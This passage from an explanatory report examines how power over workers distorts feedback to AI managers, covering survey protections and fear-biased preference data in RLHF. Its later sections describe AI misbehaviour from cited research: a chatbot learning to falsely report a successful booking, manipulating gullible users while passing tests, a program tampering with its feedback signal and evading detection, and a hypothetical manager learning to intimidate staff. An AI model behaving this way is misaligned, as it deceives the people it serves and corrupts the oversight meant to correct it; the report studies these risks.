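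The limits also depend on the message being stronger than the existing pressure. Suppose the true satisfaction of a shop's staff averages 4, but they report an average of 6 because the manager sets their shifts. Telling them that the manager expects low ratings might lower the reported average only to 5.8, because few would believe that the manager wants complaints. Telling them that the manager expects high ratings might raise it to 6.2. The manager would conclude that the true average is between 5.8 and 6.2, and the narrow range would make this wrong answer look precise. The method suits a collector who worries that respondents are guessing a study's purpose, but it is unreliable when respondents are worried about their jobs.

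de Quidt and colleagues note a further complication. When an experimenter stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, the wish to please may be part of what the experiment is meant to study. In the warehouse experiment, workers who tell the AI boss what it wants to hear are the reason for running it, so the company shouldn't try to remove their eagerness to please from the results.

### Distortion that no test detects

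All of the experiments measure differences between conditions, so they miss any caution that is the same in every condition. In the warehouse, 40% of workers told the powerless AI about problems. The table would look the same if 50% had problems to report but a tenth of the workforce wouldn't confide theirs to anybody. The 12-point loss is still a fair estimate of how much the AI's power reduces reporting, but the true share of workers with problems may be higher than 40%.

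A list experiment can hide a person's answer from their manager, but Blair and colleagues point out that it can't help with things people won't admit to themselves. A supervisor who needs to believe that he treats his team fairly will leave "I have favorites" out of his count, even if no one else could tell that he had counted it.

None of these methods would find anything wrong with the answer of the shop assistant who stopped wanting fixed days off. She would give the same rating to her manager, to an outsider and on a list, and she would be no more likely to quit than anyone else who is content. The methods also can't reveal a problem nobody has asked about.

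## Collecting answers so that honesty is safe

If a company finds that its staff are hiding problems from their AI manager, it can change who asks for feedback, when they ask, or how the system records the answers, so that a frank answer is less likely to hurt the person who gives it. Each of these protections has a drawback, often that the company is less able to help the person who spoke up.

### Keeping the decider away from the answers

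Andon Labs could let Luna keep setting the shifts and pay an outside researcher to ask the staff about them. The researcher would give Luna and the lab only totals. Neither could then reward or punish a worker for an individual answer, so *k* in the reporting model falls toward zero for any worker who trusts the arrangement.

If a worker tells the researcher that her last paycheck was two shifts short, nobody can correct the error without learning whose paycheck it was. The researcher can ask her permission to pass on that one complaint under her name, while keeping the rest of the interview private. Asking first is slower than going straight to the boss, but it lets her choose what to risk.

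The separation fails if the decider can see the answers some other way. An AI manager that handles the company's email could open the researcher's report and find everyone's comments attached. The researcher should keep the raw answers on a separate system, and the contract should give the company no right to see them.

Keeping answers out of decisions can also help people be candid when they are afraid of hurting someone else. On Upwork, a poor public rating can lose a freelancer work, so clients feel bad about giving one. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that public ratings there rose gradually from 2005, and by 2014, 80.7% were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Private feedback, which did less damage to a freelancer's prospects, didn't inflate in the same way.

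### Anonymous or confidential

Anonymous answers protect people even from a dishonest or careless collector, who has no names to disclose. But the collector can't ask a follow-up question, offer help or check the answers against later resignations. Confidential answers allow all of that, but they are safe only while the names stay secret, and a hacker, a court order or a new owner could expose them years later.

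Leaving out names doesn't make answers anonymous if other details identify people. In a shop with one night cashier, a comment from "a cashier who works nights" has only one possible author. Averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a manager's dashboard updates the average rating after every reply. Ten workers average 5.0, so their ratings add up to 50. An eleventh worker replies and the average drops to 4.7. The total must now be 52, so the newest rating was a 2. Hiding the averages of groups smaller than ten wouldn't have helped. To prevent this, the company would have to wait for several new replies before each update, so it would learn about problems later.

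### Waiting until there is nothing left to decide

Retaliation is less of a threat once the other side has made its decision. Until May 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could leave negative ratings for each other, and the site published each one immediately. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels analyzed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a negative rating, the seller had gone second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day.

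While advising eBay, Bolton and colleagues ran laboratory tests of a "blind" system in which neither side could see the other's rating before giving its own. Some people leave good ratings in the hope of getting one back, and without those ratings, complaints might have become overrepresented. To protect buyers, eBay instead added star ratings in May 2007 that sellers could see only as averages, and only after receiving at least ten in a year. In May 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings at all, so they could no longer warn one another about bad buyers.

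Airbnb tested hidden reviews in a randomized experiment. Hosts and guests in one group could read each other's reviews immediately, while those in the other had to wait until both had written one or a deadline had passed. Holtz and Fradkin report that hiding the reviews made guests 12% more likely and hosts 17% more likely to write something negative. But guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they had less chance to retaliate against a critical host.

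However, the average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. Unless guests were still afraid, fear of retaliation can't have been the main reason for Airbnb's high ratings. Missing reviews also contributed. When Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had gone many days without writing a review, 70% more of them wrote one, and the share of five-star ratings was eight percentage points lower. Although hiding reviews made them franker, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that it did not reduce adverse selection, the tendency of a market to attract or keep bad traders.

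Luna and a shop assistant could review each other in the same way, with both reviews locked until both were finished. This would stop Luna from writing a bad review in revenge, but not from giving the assistant fewer shifts the following week. Unlike most hosts and guests, the two would have to keep dealing with each other. Waiting works better when a decision is final. For example, a company could ask job applicants about its AI interviewer after telling them the result, though rejected applicants would then rate it lower, as the students in the mock interviews did.

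### Why people can defeat a die

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to keep any single answer from proving anything. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses a die. A worker rolls it where the interviewer can't see. If it lands on 1 or 2, she says "yes" regardless of the truth, and otherwise she answers truthfully. If she is asked whether her supervisor has hit her and says "yes", he can't tell whether she is accusing him or the die landed on 1 or 2.

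The collector can still estimate the overall share. If the supervisor's company has hit 10% of its workers, a third of all workers will say "yes" because of the die, and 10% of the other two thirds will say it because it is true, for a total of 40%. Subtracting the third and dividing by two thirds gives the original 10%.

This works only if people who have nothing to report say "yes" when the die tells them to. A worker who fears her supervisor may say "no" whatever she rolls, and nobody can catch her. If half of the unharmed workers who roll a 1 or 2 do this, only 25% of all workers will say "yes", and the formula will give an estimate of −12.5% for the share of workers who have been hit.

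Victims also lose their protection. If unharmed workers never say "yes", every "yes" comes from someone whose supervisor hit her, so she is as exposed as if the company had asked her directly. Once victims realize this, they will say "no" too.

*Sex, lies, and measurement* (Chuang, Dupas and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people follow such instructions in surveys about sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. Many apparently did not, whether the survey used randomised response or a list experiment. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) found that randomised response worked better in the laboratory than theory predicts, but that people's behaviour moved toward the theoretical prediction when they could learn from others' experience. The method may therefore work better in a single survey of strangers than in a monthly survey of coworkers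 who discuss it with each other.

### Letting the system add the noise

With hard garbling, the worker answers the question and the recording system does the randomizing. It always records a "yes" as a "yes", but it changes a random share of "no" answers to "yes". Workers are never asked to give a false "yes", so they can't defeat the method by refusing to give one. Even if every worker says "no", the records will contain some "yes" answers, so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the worker said "yes".

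Suppose the system flips 20% of "no" answers and 25% of the final records say "yes". If *s* is the share of workers who intended to say "yes", the recorded share is *s* + 0.20 × (1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives

(0.25 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.0625

So 6.25% of workers meant to say "yes". They account for only a quarter of the recorded "yes" answers, and the system created the rest.

That can be enough to change a victim's decision. Suppose reporting harassment is worth 5 to her, with 2 for the relief of telling someone and 3 for the chance that the company will act. She sees a 10% chance that her answer will leak to her supervisor, whose revenge would do her 100 worth of harm if he were certain that she had accused him. If the company asks her directly, the expected harm from reporting is 10, so she keeps quiet. With garbling, a leaked "yes" makes him only 25% sure that she accused him. If his revenge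 shrinks in proportion, the expected harm falls to 2.5, and she is better off reporting. Garbling also makes keeping quiet less safe, because the system might turn her "no" into a "yes".

The protection is weaker when a problem is common and people report it freely. If half the workers meant to say "yes", 60% of the records would be "yes", and a supervisor who saw a "yes" could be 83% sure that the worker meant it.

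### A trial in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university research institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers to direct questions or to hard garbling with a flipping rate of 20%.

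| Type of harassment | Known through the factory's own channels | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The relative increases differ widely, but in each case garbling led four or five more workers in every hundred to report a problem. The percentage-point increases are also more reliable. The 1.5% who reported physical harassment when asked directly were about six people, so one or two more would have changed the 290% increase a lot. The factory figures are the researchers' estimates of how many of all the workers they asked directly had also complained internally. They show that a low number of internal complaints is weak evidence that few workers have problems.

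The researchers also tried two ways to make workers feel safe. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies to build rapport, and some left out identifying questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither method had a statistically significant effect in the main analysis, though leaving out the team questions came close to significance for physical harassment. Rapport may have encouraged women to report sexual harassment and discouraged men from doing so, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but that difference could be due to chance. Combining rapport and fewer identifying questions with garbling seemed to work better than their separate effects would suggest, most clearly for threats.

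The interviewers introduced garbling by telling workers, "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue," and this reassurance may account for part of garbling's effect. But it doesn't seem to have made workers franker in general. The next sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, was asked directly of everyone, and the two groups gave about the same answers. Confusion doesn't explain the increases in reporting. Fewer than one in ten workers in the garbling group got a comprehension question wrong, and the increases remained when the researchers changed all of those workers' recorded answers to "no".

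Some of the additional reports may be false, since garbling also protects a worker who wants to get rid of an innocent supervisor. Chassang and Zehnder saw a few false accusations in the laboratory. In the factories, workers with enough schooling to become supervisors themselves had the most to gain from lying, but garbling did not consistently affect them more than others.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues report in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025) that they have since replicated the effect in a survey of garment workers outside the factories and in a pilot study. They also planned a trial with 5,377 workers to compare flipping rates of 1% and 20%, giving everyone similar reassurances. If 1% works as well as 20%, a company could get franker answers with much less noise. They will also ask about fatal accidents, which newspapers report, to see whether garbling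 produces false claims.

### The price of noise

Flipping answers makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, the 6.25% estimate in the earlier example has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if a direct question had produced the same estimate. Matching the direct question's precision would take about five times as many people.

Much of this loss comes from not knowing how many answers the system flipped. The collector can avoid that part by having the system choose exactly 200 of the 1,000 people in advance and record "yes" for them whatever they say, instead of giving each "no" a 20% chance of changing. By the formulas of Boudreau and colleagues, the standard error then falls to about 0.9 points.

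The fixed number is also a weakness if the records leak. Suppose the system sets two answers to "yes" in a team of ten. A supervisor who knows the rule and sees three "yes" answers can be certain that someone accused him, though he can't tell who. If each answer has an independent chance of changing, he can't be certain that anyone did.

Hiding who complained is hard in a shop as small as Andon Market, whether the system changes answers at random or changes a fixed number. With five employees and an independent 20% chance of changing each answer, there is a 33% chance that the system changes none, so a lone accuser's "yes" could be the only one. Safely Report's *Garbling*, which documents a program for running such surveys, recommends fixing the number in small groups for this reason. But if the program always sets one answer in five to "yes", a second "yes" reveals that there is a real complaint.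 The program also handles only yes-or-no questions, so it can't hide a written comment.

Garbled records are a poor basis for punishing anyone. If only a quarter of recorded "yes" answers are intentional, a company that fired a supervisor over a single one would usually be acting on a complaint nobody had made. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests milder responses, such as training the manager or moving the worker to another team, and says that firing would require further investigation. Garbling can also harm workers who said "no", because a supervisor who saw the records might take revenge on them for a complaint they never made.

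### When the collector is an AI

Hard garbling protects the record, but the interviewer still hears the real answer. The interviewers in Bangladesh told workers that nobody "aside from me" would know their real answer, which was acceptable because the interviewers worked for an outside institute. If Luna phoned its staff and then garbled its own notes, it would already have heard every accusation as their boss. The garbling has to happen before the AI manager receives anything, for example on a separate web form that changes some of the answers and forwards only the garbled record.

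An AI manager may also be good at working out who wrote an unsigned comment. Li, Xiao and Li (2026) warn in *Disclose with Care* that AI agents with web search can easily re-identify people from the rich details that interview chatbots collect. Luna might not need the web, because it exchanges messages with its staff and could look for the same spelling mistakes and turns of phrase in a comment. It could also check who was on a break when the comment arrived. An outside researcher could paraphrase comments and deliver them in batches, but paraphrasing can blunt a complaint or change its meaning.

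Workers also have to believe that the garbling is real. In Bangladesh, one interviewer understood the procedure for entering answers but didn't follow it. The workers on the phone had no way to notice, but the researchers discovered it in their own checks and threw out all 101 of that interviewer's surveys, 48 of which were supposed to be garbled.

If software flips each answer with a 20% chance, a workers' representative could test it by submitting 500 practice answers of "no". About 100 should come back as "yes", and a count below 82 or above 118 would be suspicious. But the software could pass this test and still keep a secret copy of everyone's original answers, so somebody independent would have to inspect the code and control the computer it runs on.

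A union, a university or a survey firm that answers to both sides could do this better than the employer. Boudreau and colleagues think a third party can earn workers' trust over repeated surveys. They suggest that randomised response, despite its flaws, may be the better choice if no such party exists, because workers control the die themselves and can trust it even if they trust nobody else in the process.

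### Letting people edit what they said

Another protection is to let people remove identifying details after an interview. Li and colleagues tested this with 188 people who told a chatbot about using AI in job interviews, which some consider cheating. They randomly assigned participants to submit the transcript as it was, edit it freely, or edit it with an AI that highlighted names, dates, places and other identifying details. The AI offered to replace each one with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

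Editing with the AI's help removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Free editing increased them by 2.6%, because some people added explanations. The answers stayed about as relevant and clear in every group, so the extra privacy didn't noticeably reduce their value to the researchers. But the quarter of people who had revealed the most details, about 13 each, removed only 36% of them. People in all groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, even though only one group had become much harder to identify.

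Editing the transcript protects people from those who read it later, much as hard garbling does. But the chatbot and the company that runs its model have already received the original, so editing comes too late if the chatbot is also the boss. Deleting names also won't disguise a complaint that only one person could have made, such as a cashier's account of an argument with Luna on Tuesday night.

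### Showing that answers lead somewhere

To win back workers who have given up on surveys, a company has to show them that it acts on what they say, but a visible response can reveal who complained. If a worker reports her supervisor on Monday and he is sent to a training course on Wednesday, he may well guess that she reported him. Boudreau and colleagues count such legitimate actions as leaks in their model, because they expose the worker just as a stolen file would.

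A company can reduce this risk by responding to totals rather than to individual reports. Every three months, it could announce what share of staff reported a problem and what it had changed, and it could send all supervisors to the same training. Training every supervisor would not have been very wasteful in the Bangladeshi factories, where the researchers estimated that 72% of teams had at least one worker whose supervisor had threatened them.

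The same data give a reason for caution about waiting for a second complaint. Among teams with at least one report of sexual harassment, only 8% had another. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a rule requiring two complaints would miss most cases. The isolation is partly a result of the sampling, because these figures come from about seven workers per team and a full team averaged 53. At the estimated rate of 7.7%, a full team would include about four people willing to report sexual harassment under garbling. But a company that hears from only a few people in each team would still miss most cases if it waited for two of them to report harassment.

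Boudreau and colleagues also describe a strategy from earlier theoretical work in which a company first makes individual reports vague enough that workers are willing to complain, but does little about the complaints. It then keeps the reports equally vague and gradually strengthens its response. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real company, and workers may become cautious again once a "yes" can do their supervisor real harm.

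eBay offers some evidence that safer feedback can improve behavior. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed sellers before and after they lost the power to leave negative ratings in 2008. Buyers became more satisfied, and sellers were no more likely to quit the site, which suggests that the existing sellers had started to treat buyers better. However, unhappy buyers could take their money elsewhere, and a supervisor whose workers can't afford to leave faces less pressure to improve.

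### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. An AI manager in Paris therefore can't legally judge a worker's mood from her tone of voice on a feedback call. It could still analyze the words of her emails for signs of discontent, unless data protection law forbids it.

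The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for couriers, drivers and others who work through digital platforms. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether the data come from facial expressions or words. These systems also may not process private conversations, including those between workers and their representatives, or predict whether someone will join a union. Feeding a courier's answers to a wellbeing survey into the software that assigns deliveries would probably break these rules, even if the courier had answered voluntarily.

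EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has done so. The directive also applies only to digital labor platforms, so it wouldn't protect the staff of an ordinary shop with an AI manager.

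## Training a model on answers given under power

A company may use its staff's feedback to train the AI that manages them. A guarded answer then does more than mislead the person who reads it, because the trained model can repeat the mistake with everyone it manages.

Suppose an AI manager shows workers two replies to a complaint about the schedule and asks which is better. Reply A defends the schedule, and reply B admits that it is unfair. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, in which the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−(*v*A − *v*B)), where *v* is a reply's value to the person choosing.

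If A is truly worth 0.5 less to the workers than B, 38% of them choose A. If fear of the manager adds 1.0 to A, it seems to be worth 0.5 more than B, and 62% choose it. The reward model learns only from the choices, so it scores A above B.

Collecting more choices makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. A's true lead is −0.5, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 choices and from 0.46 to 0.54 after 10,000.

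Fear can distort the reward model even if only some workers are afraid. If half are afraid, the choices split evenly and the reward model scores the two replies the same. If a fifth are afraid, about 43% choose A, and the reward model still correctly ranks B higher, but by 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The developer next trains the manager to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze an idealized version of this step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole method.) Training there multiplies the odds of each reply by e^(*β* × score), where *β* measures how strongly training favors high scores. If the manager starts out writing A and B equally often and *β* is 4, A's lead of 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 7.4, and the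 manager ends up writing A 88% of the time. If the workers had chosen candidly, it would write A 12% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, not fear. But their proofs apply to any trait that people's choices favor. The proofs assume a reward model with unlimited data, so the bias they describe doesn't come from having too few answers. The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected them. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on feedback can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, depending on which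 replies score higher.

### Why choices alone can't reveal fear

Many combinations of preference and fear would produce the 62% in the example. The workers may prefer A by 0.5 and fear nothing, dislike it by 0.5 and have a fear that adds 1.0 in its favor, or dislike it by 2 and have a fear that adds 2.5.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes and biases. Any reward function fits any behavior if one can choose the planner freely. For example, a worker who always praises the manager may want to please it and act sensibly, or she may want to annoy it and consistently do the opposite of what she wants.

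The second explanation sounds absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes the program hardly any longer, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just has certain habits is among the simplest. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is probably longer, though they argue for this and don't prove it. They also assume the observer can already predict every choice the person will make, so watching for longer wouldn't help.

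A developer therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the choices themselves. A reasonable one is that hiding workers' answers from their manager removes their fear but doesn't change how much they like A and B. The developer could then send the same pair of replies to randomly selected workers through an outside researcher who reports only totals. If 38% of these workers choose A, compared with 62% of those whose manager can see their answers, fear is worth 1.0. The same results would also fit workers who sincerely like A more while their boss is watching. Few people would believe that explanation, because they share beliefs about how frightened people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann think people need such shared beliefs to understand one another at all.

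Asking workers to explain their choices could also help. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that a choice between two replies doesn't show why a person preferred one or how strongly. They analyzed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave, from the public dataset PRISM. Of the roughly half who asked for truthfulness, some wanted the AI to cite sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views.

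*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what 1,396 people in the same dataset said they wanted with how they rated more than 29,000 replies. People who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the comment in an earlier conversation. Their rankings of general qualities, such as creativity and safety, didn't predict that weight. So a specific comment can show what a rating rewards. But the chatbots in PRISM had no power over the people rating them, and a worker who is afraid to choose B is unlikely to say so in a comment.

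### Where power enters today's data

Ordinary chatbot users have little to fear from giving an honest rating, but their ratings can still mislead a developer, much as the rickshaw drivers' praise did. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) recount how a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI said one cause was a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

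*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found something similar in real conversations with a chatbot. Some had a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, meaning to leave them less in control of their own beliefs or actions. Those conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. In both cases, users seem to have liked what they were getting, at least at the time.

Paid annotators, who compare or label replies for a living, are in a weaker position because a platform or client can reject their work or remove them. AI developers and researchers now check annotators closely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset from several countries, reports that the researchers removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple checks. Annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and the researchers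 removed those who repeatedly gave poor justifications or seemed to have an AI write them.

Software does some of the checking. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judged whether an AI agent's actions leaked private information, and a language model scored every explanation they wrote. The researchers reviewed each annotator with many low scores by hand and deleted all of that person's work if they agreed with the model. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes an interface that flagged annotators who selected and copied text, which might mean they were pasting it into a chatbot. The researchers also hid three test questions in every batch of 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two.

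These checks are reasonable, since a dataset of human preferences is of little use if a chatbot produced it. A test question that tells people which answer to select is unlikely to bias their opinions. Scoring explanations is riskier, because an annotator who dislikes a reply for sounding condescending may still choose it if that choice is easier to justify. Careless annotators are also hard to tell from honest ones with unusual tastes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the standard ways of checking annotators' work don't carry over well to preference data.

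Checking whether annotators agree with one another, or with the researchers, gives them a stronger reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a platform rejects choices that differ from the majority's. An annotator who prefers reply B but expects three quarters of her colleagues to choose reply A protects her pay by choosing A. This is the yes-men problem with the majority in place of the boss. If the others reason the same way, they can all end up choosing a reply that few of them like.

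Developers have differed on whether to select annotators by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's early work with a 2022 project at Anthropic, which "did not filter workers based on agreement" and banned only a small number of people for very poor work. The Anthropic researchers hoped that a large, varied set of judgments would be worth as much as a smaller, more thoroughly checked set.

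Working conditions could also bias the data, even if no one is trying to please a checker. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that annotators under prolonged stress may come to favor replies that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of choices come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. If choices would otherwise split evenly, 53% of them will favor comfort, and the reward model will score the comforting reply 0.12 higher than the alternative. That difference is small, but it could recur in every conversation about distress.

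Hiring more people through the same company wouldn't remove the shift, because the new annotators would work under the same conditions. They would also add less information than the same number of independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent people.

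This is a hypothesis, and its two proponents acknowledge that there is little evidence for it. Most of what researchers know about strain among annotators comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and nobody has shown that strain changes the choices of people who compare chatbot replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for preferences that drift during a shift or change suddenly when the annotators' employer changes its policies. The same approach could test for fear of rejection. If a platform tightened its checks on Monday and annotators' choices moved toward the majority's by Wednesday, caution would be a likely cause.

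Extending these findings to fear of an AI is conjecture, because none of the studies measured whether annotators favor a model out of fear of it. Annotators depend on platforms and clients, and software may score their explanations, but the model whose replies they compare ordinarily doesn't control their pay. That kind of fear would distort preference data if the people rating an AI also worked for it or needed its approval, as the staff at Andon Market do.

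### When the system gains from praise

So far, the AI manager has benefited from fear without doing anything to cause it. Suppose now that a chain of shops retrains its AI manager every three months to get higher ratings from the staff. Over three rounds, the manager becomes worse to work for and also more intimidating:

| Round | True quality | Added by deference | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|
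| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Training keeps any change that raises the reported rating. A change that lowers true quality by 1 point but adds 1.5 points of deference raises the rating by half a point, so training keeps it. For example, the manager might start mentioning next month's shifts whenever it asks for feedback. This can happen without any plan to frighten people, as long as some versions happen to be more intimidating than others and get better ratings. After two such changes, the company sees the rating rise from 6 to 7, while a survey by someone the staff trusted would show a fall from 6 to 4.

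No one has documented this happening with an AI manager. In the closest experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

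The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes but began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather. This was harder for the second model to recognize as harmful.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging them, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and gave everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training, because the tests didn't include the hints that triggered the behavior.

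These simulated users were pleased or misled, not afraid, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated feedback wasn't realistic in every setting. But real people can also fail to notice when an AI works against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants discuss imaginary dilemmas with an AI that either tried to help or secretly promoted a bad option. In emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to the manipulative AI and 13% after talking to the helpful one. Yet 86% of them found the manipulative AI helpful, compared with 87% for the helpful one. Training on those ratings would have done little to favor the helpful AI.

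Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't tailor its behavior to that person. But an AI manager has its staff's messages, sick-day records and requests for extra hours, and could learn from them who can't risk complaining. Training that rewarded praise could then produce a manager that pressures those workers and is pleasant to the rest, and its average rating would still look excellent.

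### Systems that can steer what they learn

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) described the general problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, several years before any shop had an AI manager. They studied systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever goal the parent names. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, which is worth 10, than as a doctor, which is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change which goal it can expect to end up with.

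They then put a program in the child's place in a simple game, with money to collect for the banker's goal and a stethoscope for the doctor's. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned not to ask. Without an answer, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it went for the money and expected a reward of 4.9. Judged by the goal the parents would have named, it earned −0.1. An AI manager that learned its goals from its staff might likewise avoid asking about the schedule, if not knowing what the staff think scored better than hearing a complaint.

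A process can also go wrong without being riggable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, and the child can't guess which. The child then can't favor one career by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, that choice still determines the goal. In the game, the program asked the father because he was closer, even though the researchers had made the mother's answer the correct one. An AI manager that surveys whoever is on shift has the same flaw, even if it isn't choosing people who will praise it.

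Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control. They show that basing the goal on a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. A system that must pursue the goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead pursue the goal that person would have written had the system never been switched on. The equivalent for an AI manager would be to pursue the goal its staff would state if it had no power over them.

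That is a good definition of the target, but somebody still has to estimate it, and that still requires answers from people who feel safe. The fix is also hard to combine with human supervision. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can change while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so much of it has to be right from the start.

### Asking about something other than what was just done

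*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes changing the training itself. Normally, a system receives feedback on the action it takes, so if that action distorts the feedback, training rewards the distortion. Under decoupled approval, the system picks two actions independently, carries out one and receives feedback on the other.

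Imagine an AI manager that can either threaten or help its staff, who privately rate threats at 3 and help at 6. A threat frightens them into adding 4 points to whatever they rate next. In ordinary training, threats score 7 and help scores 6, so the manager learns to threaten. With decoupled approval, the staff are equally likely to be rating either kind of treatment, whatever the manager has just done:

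| What the manager just did | Staff's rating of threats | Staff's rating of help |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened them | 7 | 10 |
| Helped them | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 8 |

Help now leads by 3 points, the same margin as in the staff's private ratings. Fear still raises both averages, but it raises them equally, so it no longer gives threats an advantage.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a virtual world where a program collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the program's feedback, and it could raise its score by moving them. With ordinary training, the program tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes. The better of their two decoupled versions did so in 6%, the same rate as a program trained on feedback it couldn't change. Much of the improvement came from scoring each action by a supervisor's approval instead of by later rewards. That change alone reduced tampering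 to 18%. Penalizing tampering directly didn't work. The program learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and tampered in 84% of episodes.

Decoupling depends on the assumption that an action distorts all feedback equally, which probably isn't true of fear. Staff who have just been threatened would inflate their rating of threats more than their rating of help. If the threat adds 7 points to their rating of threats and only 1 to their rating of help, both averages come to 6.5 and the manager has no reason to prefer helping. If the difference were slightly bigger, the manager would learn to threaten again. Decoupling therefore suits a manager that makes its staff more agreeable in general, but not one that makes them afraid to criticize something in particular.

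### What to do with suspect answers

A developer who already has suspect answers could record how much each respondent depends on the system and adjust for it. Asking people directly about their dependence may backfire. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) had annotators reflect on how their own social position affected their judgments of fairness. Some worried about privacy, and some wrote very little or avoided the task. A worker is even less likely to tell her employer that she can't afford to lose her job, and if she does, the employer learns how much power it has over her.

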